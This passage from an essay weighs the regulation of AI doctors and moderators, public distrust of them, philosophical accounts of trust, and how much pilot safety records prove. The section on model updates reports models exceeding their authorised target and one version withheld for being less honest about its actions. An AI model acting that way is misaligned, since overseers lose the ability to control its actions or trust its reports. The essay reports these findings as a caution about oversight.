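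Doctors reply that responsibility for a patient goes beyond choosing treatments. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) argues that physicians have always adapted to new tools while keeping their core responsibilities. On this view, a doctor who adjusts the driver's lisinopril also notices that he has lost weight, asks how he is coping since his wife died, and remains responsible for him next month. The argument is strongest for patients who have a doctor like that. The AI may offer more continuity to someone whose prescriptions come from a different stranger each time.

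Supporters of the Cicero bill suspect that doctors are also protecting their incomes, and the bill states that regulation should not serve the economic interests of traditional health professions. The people arguing for restrictions do often have something to lose. Two of the three sponsors of California's SB 903 are professional associations, one of psychologists and the other of marriage and family therapists. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In a Sermo survey cited in eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, no physicians thought that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight.

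But a financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and the other side has one too. Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions benefit AI companies. Doctors also know things about patients that software developers don't, so their unanimity could reflect experience as well as self-interest.

A better way to judge a restriction is to ask what evidence would lift it. If a medical board says it will lift a restriction once an independent trial shows that the blood pressure AI causes no more strokes or kidney injuries than doctors do, a company can commission the trial and see whether the board keeps its word. If no result would be enough, the charge of protectionism is more plausible. The AMA's October framework does well on this test. Its policy that AI tools must work within a physician-led team, reported in Texas Medical Association's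 *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, does less well because the requirement doesn't depend on how the AI performs.

The same test shows a weakness in the Cicero bill, which presumes that an AI service is allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk supported by data. The bill fairly compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also gained authority through supervised practice. But they had to qualify before they treated anyone, and the public didn't have to prove they were dangerous.

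### State bills and a national standard

So far, legislators have been more willing to restrict AI clinicians than to license them. Earlier versions of the Cicero bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, while the restrictions in Illinois and Texas are law. The bill may return, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for its members to debate. In Congress, H.R. 238 would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the FDA approved it and the state authorised it, which would remove one of the legal doubts about Utah's pilots.

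The federal government could also make much of this state legislation irrelevant. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap for AI in medicine. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, CMS would like to replace state rules with a national standard. It also plans to work with the FDA on a "competency-based" way of approving AI devices, which might override state requirements that differ from the FDA's.

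CMS proposes to judge AI by whether it is "better than today". That standard is low for the driver with no doctor, since an AI that controlled his blood pressure reasonably safely would meet it, but much higher for a patient whose doctor has known her for 20 years. A single national licence would have to set one standard for both of them or, like Abu Dhabi's framework, tie permission to particular activities and patients. The roadmap isn't binding. Until Congress or a federal agency turns it into law, the driver's AI could need a doctor to review every dose in Texas while Utah tests how much of that review it can remove.

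## How people respond when the moderator or doctor is an AI

A licensing board can ask for trial results before it lets an AI treat patients, but a patient, or a citizen invited to a public meeting, often knows only that an AI is involved. Researchers test how much that knowledge matters by describing the same task to everyone and changing only whether a person or an AI performs it. Approval is usually lower when an AI performs the task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this difference the AI penalty.

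### The AI penalty in Germany

A February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults, who matched the German population in age, gender, region and education, described 12 tasks involved in running an online public discussion. Some were a moderator's ordinary work, such as flagging disruptive behaviour, summarising contributions or checking facts. Others included choosing a balanced group of participants, translating, and role-playing an opposing view. Each respondent read descriptions of six randomly chosen tasks, three done by AI and three by humans. After each one, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a discussion and rated its likely quality, for instance whether it would be fair and whether they would trust it.

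When humans did the task, 47.4% of people were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Average willingness fell by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, a modest drop given a standard deviation of about two points. Most people who would join a discussion with a human moderator would probably still join one with an AI moderator.

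The drop in willingness did not depend on respondents' general views on technology, but it did depend on their views on AI. The drop grew by 0.13 for each point higher that someone rated AI's risks to society, and shrank by 0.07 for each point higher that they rated the benefits of AI. People who used AI more at work or at home were also slightly less put off, although they expected no better quality.

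The penalty was also smaller among people who believed more strongly that AI could develop a sense of humour, a personality, consciousness or morals, shrinking by 0.10 for each point on the scale. At that rate, someone three points above the average would show no penalty. This is a little worrying, because whether an AI could develop a sense of humour has almost nothing to do with whether it summarises a debate fairly. An organiser might be able to attract more participants by giving the AI a warm voice and a first name, without making it a better moderator.

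Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run discussion why they felt that way, and used a language model to sort the answers. Distrust or fear of AI came up in 45% of the answers, and a preference for dealing with humans in 13%.

None of the respondents tried an AI moderator, so the survey measured first impressions. But people invited to a real discussion have little else to go on when deciding whether to take part. Experiments such as those with the Habermas Machine don't measure how first impressions affect that decision, because they pay or require people to participate.

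The bigger problem is that an AI chair may keep more people away on one side of a debate than on the other. Suppose 200 supporters and 200 opponents of closing the main street to cars would come to a meeting with a human chair. If an AI chair puts off 10% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents, 180 supporters and 150 opponents attend. Even if the AI runs the discussion fairly, opponents will be underrepresented. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", which depends on attitudes to AI and cuts across the familiar gaps in education and income.

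### The same message with a different label

Some of the penalty might come from people imagining that an AI moderator would write clumsy or tactless messages. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, removes that possibility by using identical text under the labels "AI" and "human". The researchers generated heated online conversations and added a message from a facilitator. They tested ten kinds of message, including ones that acknowledged people's feelings, looked for common ground, or described how most people behave.

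Participants rated an AI facilitator lower than a human one on both warmth and competence, although they read the same words from each. They also rated legitimacy and fairness, but the project's summary gives no separate results for these and no sample size, so it doesn't settle whether people think an AI facilitator is less fair.

Earlier research on fairness is mixed. Wojcieszak, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI Enhance People’s Support for Online Moderation*, ran six experiments with 6,728 people in three countries. Participants considered humans more just than AI, except at recommending news, although the researchers had predicted that people would prefer AI, or humans with AI assistance, for jobs such as moderating content. But *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) found no difference in perceived fairness between a human mediator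 and an automated one, and only slightly higher trustworthiness for the human. The two mediators wrote different messages, and the human's sounded more natural, so the small gap in trust may have been a reasonable response to the automated mediator's worse writing.

The penalty may also fade with experience. In the ten-message study, people who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than people who hadn't. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, report that their bot widened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was an AI. So disclosure may deter some people from joining a discussion, but the AI can still be useful to those who do. Experience isn't always a good guide, however, since people in DeepMind's charity discussions felt more included by a facilitator that hadn't made participation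 measurably more even.

### Does distrust of AI doctors grow with the stakes?

People also trust medical advice less when they think it involves AI. Psychologists at the University of Würzburg told participants that advice came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor (Bartsch, *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*, 2024). They were also less willing to follow it (MDLinx, 2024, same title).

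In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, a study of 1,762 American adults, Chen and Cui report that people trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to see her, if she used AI. They trusted her most when she explicitly said she didn't use it. Distrust was about as common among Democrats as among Republicans, and it didn't vary with age or education. Doctors who tell patients that they use AI, as Texas requires, may therefore lose patients to colleagues who advertise that they don't use it.

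Experiments have given mixed results on whether people mind an AI more when they have more to lose. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes experiments from 2020 in which Juravle and colleagues found that Americans trusted human doctors more than AI ones, and that the gap was wider for high-risk diseases. Later experiments mostly haven't found the same pattern.

Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021), in *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, asked 452 Americans to imagine that a changing mole had turned out to be skin cancer. For half of them it was at stage 0, which the scenario described as not severe, and for the rest it was at stage 2. The diagnosis came from a doctor, a doctor using AI, or an AI alone. People were less inclined to follow the AI alone, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but severity had no significant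 effect overall. The one significant difference went the opposite way from 2020. A doctor using AI had an advantage over AI alone only when the cancer was less severe. (This was one of several comparisons, so it could be a fluke.)

A 2023 study compared leukaemia with sleep apnoea, and Healthcare in Europe reports that the disease made no difference to trust in AI. About 52% of participants chose a human doctor over the AI, according to Oncology Practice Management's *Would You Trust an AI Doctor?*.

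In the most recent test, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one version, the technician worked alone with reference material. In a second, he asked an AI for help, and in a third, the AI monitored the whole scan and corrected him if necessary. Kim and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advice, where a mistake matters less.

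People rated the technician as more expert when the AI watched him automatically than when he worked alone or had to ask. The advising experiment showed no such pattern. This may be because higher stakes made people keener on AI as a safety check, although a scan differs from academic advising in many other ways. When the technician made an error that the AI caught, people thought less of him, but their trust in the AI hardly changed.

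When asked directly, some people seem to trust AI less as the stakes rise. A participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) didn't want ChatGPT involved in diagnosis, except perhaps for a headache or a cold. But in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey with about 13,500 answers to each question, 43.9% trusted AI to provide reliable health information and 43.6% trusted it to be accurate about their own diagnosis. The gap would probably be larger if people trusted AI only with minor matters.

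On balance, the evidence doesn't show that distrust reliably grows with the seriousness of the illness. One reason may be that someone with a suspected serious illness, such as leukaemia, has more to fear from a machine's mistake but also more to gain if the machine is more accurate than his doctor. The way researchers ask may also matter. Participants in 2020 read about both low-risk and high-risk diseases, which invites them to compare, whereas somebody who reads only about a stage 2 cancer has no milder case in mind.

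The AI's task may affect trust more than the patient's condition does. In the 2020 experiments, trust was particularly low when the AI made the first diagnosis. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?*, found that involving a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. But Guo and Chen's *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) found that 249 participants trusted an AI's diagnosis about as little with a doctor involved as without one. An explanation of the diagnosis did raise trust, whoever gave it.

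### Moral advice from a machine

Doctors and moderators sometimes have to give moral advice, such as whether to keep treating a dying patient who can no longer speak. A team led by Jim Everett at the University of Kent studied how people respond when the adviser is an AI. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making* (Shryock, 2025) reports that participants preferred human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice. They were especially wary of an AI that gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best outcome for the greatest number. They trusted both human and AI advisers more when the advisers stuck to moral rules, particularly in cases of direct harm.

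People who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with it in future. This worry is reasonable, because giving an adviser discretion means accepting decisions one hasn't seen yet, and a single good answer is weak evidence about the next one. People can predict a human adviser's decisions partly from what they know about other humans, who mostly share their sense of what is monstrous, but they have much less knowledge to draw on with an AI. The experiment doesn't show whether they are right to expect disagreement, and it didn't test whether their distrust grew with the stakes.

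### Why people use an AI they say they distrust

Only 17% of respondents in a pair of US surveys trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, according to Medical Economics (2026). Some of the other 83% may still use it. Someone who is sure that a dermatologist would do better might ask a chatbot about a rash if the dermatologist costs $200 and has no appointment for three weeks, because the alternative is doing nothing. Most of the label experiments leave out cost and waiting time, since they offer an imaginary doctor who is free and available at once.

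Many people will accept a diagnosis from a computer even when a human is available. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis from a human. About a third fewer, 26%, signed up for one from a computer that was said to be equally accurate.

Many people also use AI alongside a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. An AI and a physician each suggested his recent diet was the cause, and their agreement made him trust the physician more. Other patients used AI to understand what a doctor had told them in a hurried appointment. Most said their trust in doctors had stayed the same or grown.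 People who use AI this way give it very little discretion, because they can ignore its answer or take it to a doctor.

However, people can come to trust an AI as they use it. Chronically ill participants in *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026) described trust that grew over repeated conversations. One called the AI a "very good listening doctor", another called it a "special private friend", and a third reported no longer really distinguishing between AI and a real person. But another participant still saw only a machine and said any trust would really be in the company and developers behind it. Interviews like these can't show how common each attitude is.

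In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work and pay. In follow-up conversations with 22 participants in the wider study, some said talking to the AI was easier than talking to a human who might judge them. But one avoided sensitive topics because they worried about anonymity, and another felt the interview lacked emotional nuance.

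There is only weak evidence that patients tell an AI the embarrassing things they hide from doctors. Guo and Chen compared AIDS with heart disease, which is similarly serious but carries far less stigma, and found that stigma did not make people prefer AI. *Reduced symptom reporting quality during human–chatbot versus human–physician interactions*, a 2026 paper cited by SciTechDaily, found that people described their symptoms less well to a chatbot than to a doctor. Patients who feel at ease with an AI may still describe their symptoms poorly, and a diagnosis depends on that description.

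### Popularity and acceptance

Heavy use of a medical chatbot would be poor evidence that it deserves trust. Suppose 1,000 people with a cough consult a chatbot that tells everyone to rest at home. If 980 of them would have recovered anyway, nearly all the users will think it gave good advice. The other 20 may not discover the mistake for months, and may never connect it with the chatbot.

Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to performance. In the 2020 experiments, telling people that the AI outperformed doctors didn't raise their trust in it, but letting them choose between the two while strongly nudging them towards the AI raised it greatly. A company could therefore try to increase trust by redesigning its sign-up page, without improving its AI. The experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that people should promote only justified, well-grounded trust,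 which rules out that approach.

A moderator still needs acceptance, because people who disagree have to take part and then live with the result. The difficult part is getting people to accept an outcome they didn't want as legitimate, which political scientists call "losers' consent".

Fulay and colleagues tested how AI might help people trust a decision that goes against them. They asked 181 people to vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, then told all of them that they had lost. Some had been interviewed by an AI, and some first saw a chart of where other participants supposedly stood and could listen to recordings of them describing their lives. The interview made people feel more heard but didn't significantly raise their trust in the decision. The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations among people who hadn't done the interview, but by only about 0.18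 among those who had, perhaps because they felt more invested in the process and minded losing more.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants losers to accept a fair result, but the researchers had chosen which participants appeared on the chart so that it would match a result fixed in advance. They had good reason to do this, since it meant everyone experienced losing. It also means that real voices and a clear chart of public opinion made people trust a decision even though the chart was skewed. An organiser who favoured one outcome could do the same, and the losers' acceptance would not reveal that the chart had been manipulated.

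An honest organiser still has to deal with the people who won't come if an AI is moderating. She could let people choose between a room with a human moderator and one with an AI, since having a choice seems to make them more comfortable. But the sceptics would then mostly talk to one another, and if they also tended to agree about the main street, neither group would hear the whole argument.

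## What trust requires as responsibility grows

A man who avoids a meeting because an AI is chairing it might say he doesn't trust the AI. Some philosophers think nobody can trust software, however well it works, because trust is the wrong attitude to take towards it. Others think it makes sense to trust an AI doctor, and that this trust puts obligations on the company behind the system.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

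*In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted "trustworthy AI" and applied the phrase to the technology itself as well as to the people behind it. Ryan accepts that people can be confident in an AI, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. A passenger in a self-driving car may meet all three conditions. But he argues that trust also requires someone who could betray you and who has the right sort of reason not to.

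Annette Baier distinguishes betrayal from disappointment, and Ryan considers two explanations of the difference. The first is that we trust people to act out of goodwill, so a friend should keep our secret because he cares about us. A developer can program an AI to sound caring, but nothing matters to it, so it can't be moved by the fact that a patient is counting on it. The second is that we trust people to do what they ought to do and hold them answerable if they fail, but it makes no sense to blame software in this way.

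The risk-assessment view treats trust as only a prediction, and AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance. He was writing about AI built for specific tasks. Today's systems can do far more, but a wider range of skills doesn't by itself give a system goodwill or make it answerable.

Ryan also worries that if patients think of the AI as the one they trusted, its makers may find it easier to avoid responsibility when it harms someone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker is still responsible for a crash even if the car made its own decision, and that it would be good if responsibility made developers more cautious. He prefers to say "reliable AI" and keep the word "trustworthy" for people and organisations.

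The argument about goodwill and answerability is stronger than the one about blame, which is partly a prediction about how people behave. Ryan supports that prediction with reasoning and examples but gives no evidence that people who trust an AI blame its makers less. Companies can also escape responsibility without any talk of trust. Doctronic tried to do so with a malpractice waiver in its original terms of service.

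*Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) defends the idea of trusting AI without claiming that AI has feelings or duties. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts an AI when she is inclined to give it discretion over something important because she expects it to do its job. She predicts that it will and also thinks that it should, since that is what it is for. For example, a doctor may fairly complain if her hospital installs a system to predict which patients will need to come back and its predictions are useless.

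The duty to meet that expectation falls on the people who design and deploy the system. By offering it to doctors to answer a medical question, they invite doctors to rely on it for some of their judgement, and they owe those doctors a system that deserves that reliance. The doctor has probably never met these people, but Nickel thinks trust is still possible. Someone quarantined at home, for example, can come to trust whoever delivers his parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several.

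Nickel contrasts this account with a simpler one from Andrea Ferrario and colleagues. In their account, a doctor trusts an AI once she has enough experience with it to stop checking its results. If it then fails, she can blame only herself for not checking. Nickel's account explains why she could also blame the company that advertised the system as reliable.

Nickel and Ryan disagree less than they seem to. Both deny that the AI itself is answerable, and both want its makers to be. Nickel sketches a version of his account in which trusting an AI means trusting its makers through the software, and Ryan has no objection to trusting companies. Their real dispute is whether using the word "trust" helps the makers avoid their obligations or commits them to more.

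Nickel seems to be right about roles, so the traveller in a strange clinic can expect a service that offers to do a doctor's work to meet a doctor's duties. Ryan is right that the traveller should then look for a person or company that will take responsibility for the service.

### What each view asks of an AI doctor

Suppose an app offers to manage a man's blood pressure. On Ryan's view, he should ask how often the app gets the dose right and, separately, whether the company is honest and will pay if the app injures him. If the company refuses all responsibility, he has nobody to trust, even if the software is excellent. Ryan would also object to an app that claimed to care about him.

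Nickel agrees that people can wrongly treat AI as human, and he describes how developers encourage this. One article for software managers recommends presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet to help build trust. But on his account, encouraging people in this way adds to the company's obligations. A company that presents its app as a doctor, for example, can't later blame a patient for not checking the dose.

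He suggests asking what question the user lets the AI answer, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether the user knows those reasons, and whether its discretion has proper limits. Nolla's acne pilot in Utah does well on the first and last of these. The AI decides which of eight creams and gels to prescribe, if any, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It may not prescribe pills or isotretinoin, or treat severe acne or pregnant women, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

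Patients also have practical reasons to use the app, which costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. But the test of whether users know the reasons is harder for patients to meet than for the clinicians Nickel had in mind. A hospital doctor can attend training or question the staff who installed the system, while a patient has only a phone and a sign-up page. Custom-mixed medicines in the pilot cost about $50 a month, so it also matters whether the company earns more when the AI recommends one.

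Official permission is another poor substitute for reasons to trust an AI. Utah's contract with Doctronic, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, says that it is not an endorsement, though a patient might assume that the state has vouched for any AI it lets prescribe. The contract also bars the company from mentioning it in advertising without the office's written approval. That rule is sensible because the contract records which laws the state won't enforce, not how well the AI performs.

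Nickel also distinguishes trusting an AI from letting it decide only because there is no other good option. If thousands of people in a rural county use an AI prescriber, they may be doing so because they have no doctor, and the company would be wrong to assume that they trust it.

Neither view settles who should pay when several companies are involved. Nickel assigns the duty to designers and deployers as a group, and Ryan extends responsibility to governments, industry leaders and research institutions. These groups are too broad for an injured patient, who needs to know which specific parties to claim compensation from.

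### The cases side by side

The table compares the systems on the assumption that human review shrinks as far as their current plans or rules allow.

| System | What it decides alone | Harm from one error | Can it be undone? | Who would notice? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's discussion platform | Whose turn it is to speak | A delayed remark | Yes | Everyone in the room | The organiser |
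| DeepMind's charity facilitators | What to say to the group | A slight pull on three people | Until they divide the money | Someone comparing many groups | The organiser |
| Habermas Machine | Which drafts the group sees | A good compromise goes unseen | Yes, in another round | Hardly anyone | The organiser |
| AI note writers on X | Which notes to propose | Wasted volunteer time | Yes | Volunteers who rate notes | The developer and X |
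| Meta's AI moderation | Whether a post stays up | A lost post or a missed scam | Usually, unless it was urgent | The author or the victim | Meta |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew a drug | Months on an unsuitable drug | Sometimes | Perhaps nobody for months | Doctronic |
| Nolla | Which acne cream to prescribe | Usually irritated skin | Nearly always | The patient | Nolla |
| AMIE | What to ask the patient | A missed disease | Sometimes not | A doctor, if she spots the gap | The doctor |
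| Garfield | The legal content of a claim | A lost claim of up to £10,000 | Sometimes | The other side or the court | Named solicitors |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | The first draft of an award | An unjust award | Rarely | The loser, who can't see the draft | An arbitrator who can't be sued |

Responsibility for errors doesn't always increase with the harm they cause. A builder can lose $40,000 to a bad award and still be unable to sue the arbitrator or the AAA. Garfield handles much smaller sums, but its solicitors can be struck off. A human name on a decision also doesn't always mean that a human made it. HealthDay reports that each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

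The column on who would notice a mistake is the most worrying for medicine. Doctronic has to tell patients how to complain to the state, but a patient whose kidneys are failing slowly may blame his age and never complain. Nolla has to report adverse events within 24 hours, which works well for a blistering rash but less well when the app keeps treating a patient's rosacea as acne, because he may just think the cream is weak.

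The state handled Nolla better than Doctronic by involving the medical board before launch. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, according to HealthDay. Someone who doesn't work for the company may be quicker to treat five disappointing cases as a pattern.

### Why responsibility isn't a single ladder

Ranking these systems from keeping a queue to deciding a lawsuit, and requiring more proof at each step, is a rough way to account for the harm from one mistake. But it understates the risk from moderators, whose individual mistakes are usually trivial but whose bias can affect everyone.

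Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and 5,100 of them oppose closing the main street to cars. All of them discuss it in small groups with the same AI facilitator, which tilts the conversation slightly toward closure and changes the minds of 3% of opponents. Those 153 votes are enough for the closure to win by 5,053 to 4,947. In a group with four opponents, the chance that the AI changes even one of their minds is only about one in nine. The AI would have changed the town's decision without anyone in the room seeing anything odd or suffering an injury that a doctor or lawyer could point to.

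A moderator also needs the consent of people who may not want to give it. A patient who dislikes AI can usually wait for a human doctor while his neighbour uses the app. But an opponent of the closure has to live with the town's decision whoever chaired the debate. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions about how reliable something is, but that we shouldn't expect them all to place their trust in the same way. A town could therefore publish excellent test results for its AI chair, and half the people at the debate could still refuse to accept the chair.

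The ladder can also mislead in the other direction. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal, and writes the reports on the normal ones with no need for a radiologist to follow up. Missing a tumour is a much more serious error than prescribing the wrong acne cream, but reporting on normal X-rays may be one of the easier jobs to hand over.

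The system clears a scan as normal only when its confidence is very high. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. If 300 scans out of 1,000 are abnormal, it would clear about 255 of the 700 normal ones and miss an abnormal one less than once on average. Radiologists would still read the other 745, which is about a quarter less work, and most of the system's mistakes would only leave them a normal scan to read. An AI that interviews patients is harder to restrict in this way, because a question it fails to ask isn't flagged for anyone to check.

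### When one fault reaches every patient

A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs are dangerous together can harm only her own patients, but an AI with the same gap in its knowledge will make the same mistake with every patient who takes both drugs, everywhere it works.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes both drugs, and 95% of doctors know the combination is dangerous. Among 200,000 patients, 200 take both. Human doctors would give about ten of them a dangerous prescription, while a single AI that lacks this knowledge would give one to all 200. The AI might still make fewer mistakes than doctors overall, and its average error rate would hide the problem. A pilot with 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody who takes both drugs.

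Second opinions lose much of their value, too. A patient who consults another doctor will probably find one who knows about the interaction, but if he opens another app that runs on the same language model, he may get the same wrong answer and feel reassured. A doctor who reviews cases one at a time may correct one bad prescription without realising it is one of 200.

The same uniformity makes faults easier to fix. Once somebody discovers the gap, the company can correct it for every patient overnight, while reaching every doctor who has the same gap could take years. That advantage depends on somebody discovering the gap, so a company that treats 200,000 patients should search its records for the same error whenever a reviewer finds one.

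### How much a clean record proves

Companies and regulators often point out that a pilot has caused no serious harm. How much this proves depends on how many patients took part. If the true risk of serious harm is p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a risk of 3%, the chance that 100 patients all escape is about 5%. So after 100 clean cases, one can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below roughly 3%. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n:

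| Patients treated without serious harm | The risk could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true risk may be far lower than these limits, since the calculation only shows what the record can rule out. For acne cream, the record isn't the only evidence, because doctors already know a lot about these drugs. Nolla's chief executive points out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. For blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding, ruling out a risk above 1 in 333 would reassure few people.

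These figures also make a pilot's evidence of safety look stronger than it is. The formula assumes independent cases, so one patient who renews 12 times doesn't count as 12 patients. It also assumes that someone notices every serious harm. If only half are noticed, the limit doubles. The limit applies to the average patient. If 1% of patients have weak kidneys, a clean record of 30,000 cases includes only about 300 of them, and the risk to that group could still be 1%.

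Cases that a doctor checked first provide little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Nolla may move to monthly spot checks after 500 patients, but doctors will have approved the prescriptions for the first 100 in advance. Only the other 400 test the AI without prior review, and even if none of them has a problem, the risk of one could still be as high as 0.75% per patient.

If a regulator demanded a risk of serious harm below 1 in 10,000, a company with 1,000 new patients a month would need two and a half years to reach the 30,000 patients required to show it. A single case of serious harm in that time, even if it was bad luck, would raise the requirement to about 47,000 patients. The regulator could learn faster by counting smaller, more frequent errors, such as renewals without an up-to-date blood test, but only if these are a good guide to the serious ones.

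Agreement with doctors is easier to measure, but small samples leave a lot of doubt there too. If doctors agree with 95 of an AI's first 100 decisions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 89% to 98%. If they agree with 475 of the first 500, the range narrows to about 93% to 97%.

A pass mark of 95%, like Nolla's, is therefore imprecise if the state applies it to 100 decisions. An AI with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. Regulators could reduce both errors by using a larger sample. They could also require the bottom of the range to exceed a minimum, which would give companies a reason to collect more cases.

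### What an update does to the record

Even 30,000 clean cases are mainly evidence about the version of the AI that handled them. A hospital wouldn't let a new trainee work alone just because the last one did well, but a company can replace the model behind an AI doctor without changing its name. Google did this with AMIE between the 2024 tests and the Boston study, so the earlier results are weak evidence about the later system.

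A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor never did. (If "never" meant none in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.) The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, regressed. OpenAI withheld it because it was less honest about its actions and didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Mint's September 2026 report, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

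OpenAI caught that regression in its own tests. A small health company that rents a model from a larger company may not have tests as good, and general tests might not reveal that the new version had stopped asking patients about bleeding.

A company can test an update by running the new version on old cases and comparing the results. This is better than refusing all updates until it has enough cases, because patients would then miss out on corrections too. The comparison is fairly easy for chest X-rays, or for the AAA's arbitrations, where all the evidence is in the documents. It is much harder for an AI that interviews patients, because the new version may ask a question that the patient in the old case never answered.

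For those systems, a doctor could go back to approving decisions in advance for the first few hundred patients after a major update. A new language model should qualify as major, and a change to the colour of a button should not. The regulator should decide what counts as major, because the company will be tempted to call everything in between minor.

A record can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. Nickel notes that old data becomes less useful as medicine and the world change. If doctors start prescribing a new drug that interacts with blood thinners, an AI with a perfect record from last year may not ask about it.

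### When later review is enough

Utah and its critics both rightly treat the end of prior review in the state's pilots as the big step. Later review can't prevent a mistake, so it can replace prior review only for mistakes that can still be undone at the time of review.

By this standard, Nolla's plan to review prescriptions weekly is reasonable. A patient whose cream is too strong may have a sore face for a few days before the doctor can change it. Expect Fitness uses AI to assign a diagnosis from a questionnaire and draft exercises for pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Most of its mistakes can also be corrected. A physical therapist can usually replace an unsuitable exercise at the next review, although a wrong diagnosis could delay treatment for something that exercise won't cure.

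August AI's pilot is more difficult. Its system renews prescriptions for stable adults for up to 90 days and screens the patients for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Many bad renewals would do no lasting harm if a reviewer caught them within a week. But if the system misses that a patient is suicidal and renews a three-month supply of a drug that is dangerous in overdose, a reviewer who catches the mistake a week later may be too late. Both August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. The regulators could use that power to let doctors review most renewals afterwards while still requiring them to approve the dangerous ones in advance.

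The same split makes sense outside medicine. Stanford's software can manage the queue unsupervised, but a person decides whether to remove someone from the discussion. A solicitor at Garfield could read a sample of the polite reminders after they go out, and check every claim close to its legal deadline before it goes out. Arbitrators have to check everything before they sign, since they can correct only minor slips afterwards.

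Later review can protect other patients even when it comes too late for the first. How many it protects depends on how soon it happens and how many cases it covers. If an AI that writes 200 prescriptions a day receives a faulty update, a weekly review of every case would begin after at most 1,400 prescriptions, and a monthly one after as many as 6,000. If the fault affects one prescription in 1,000, about six patients a month would receive a bad one, and a 10% sample of that month's cases would have a slightly less than even chance of including any of them.
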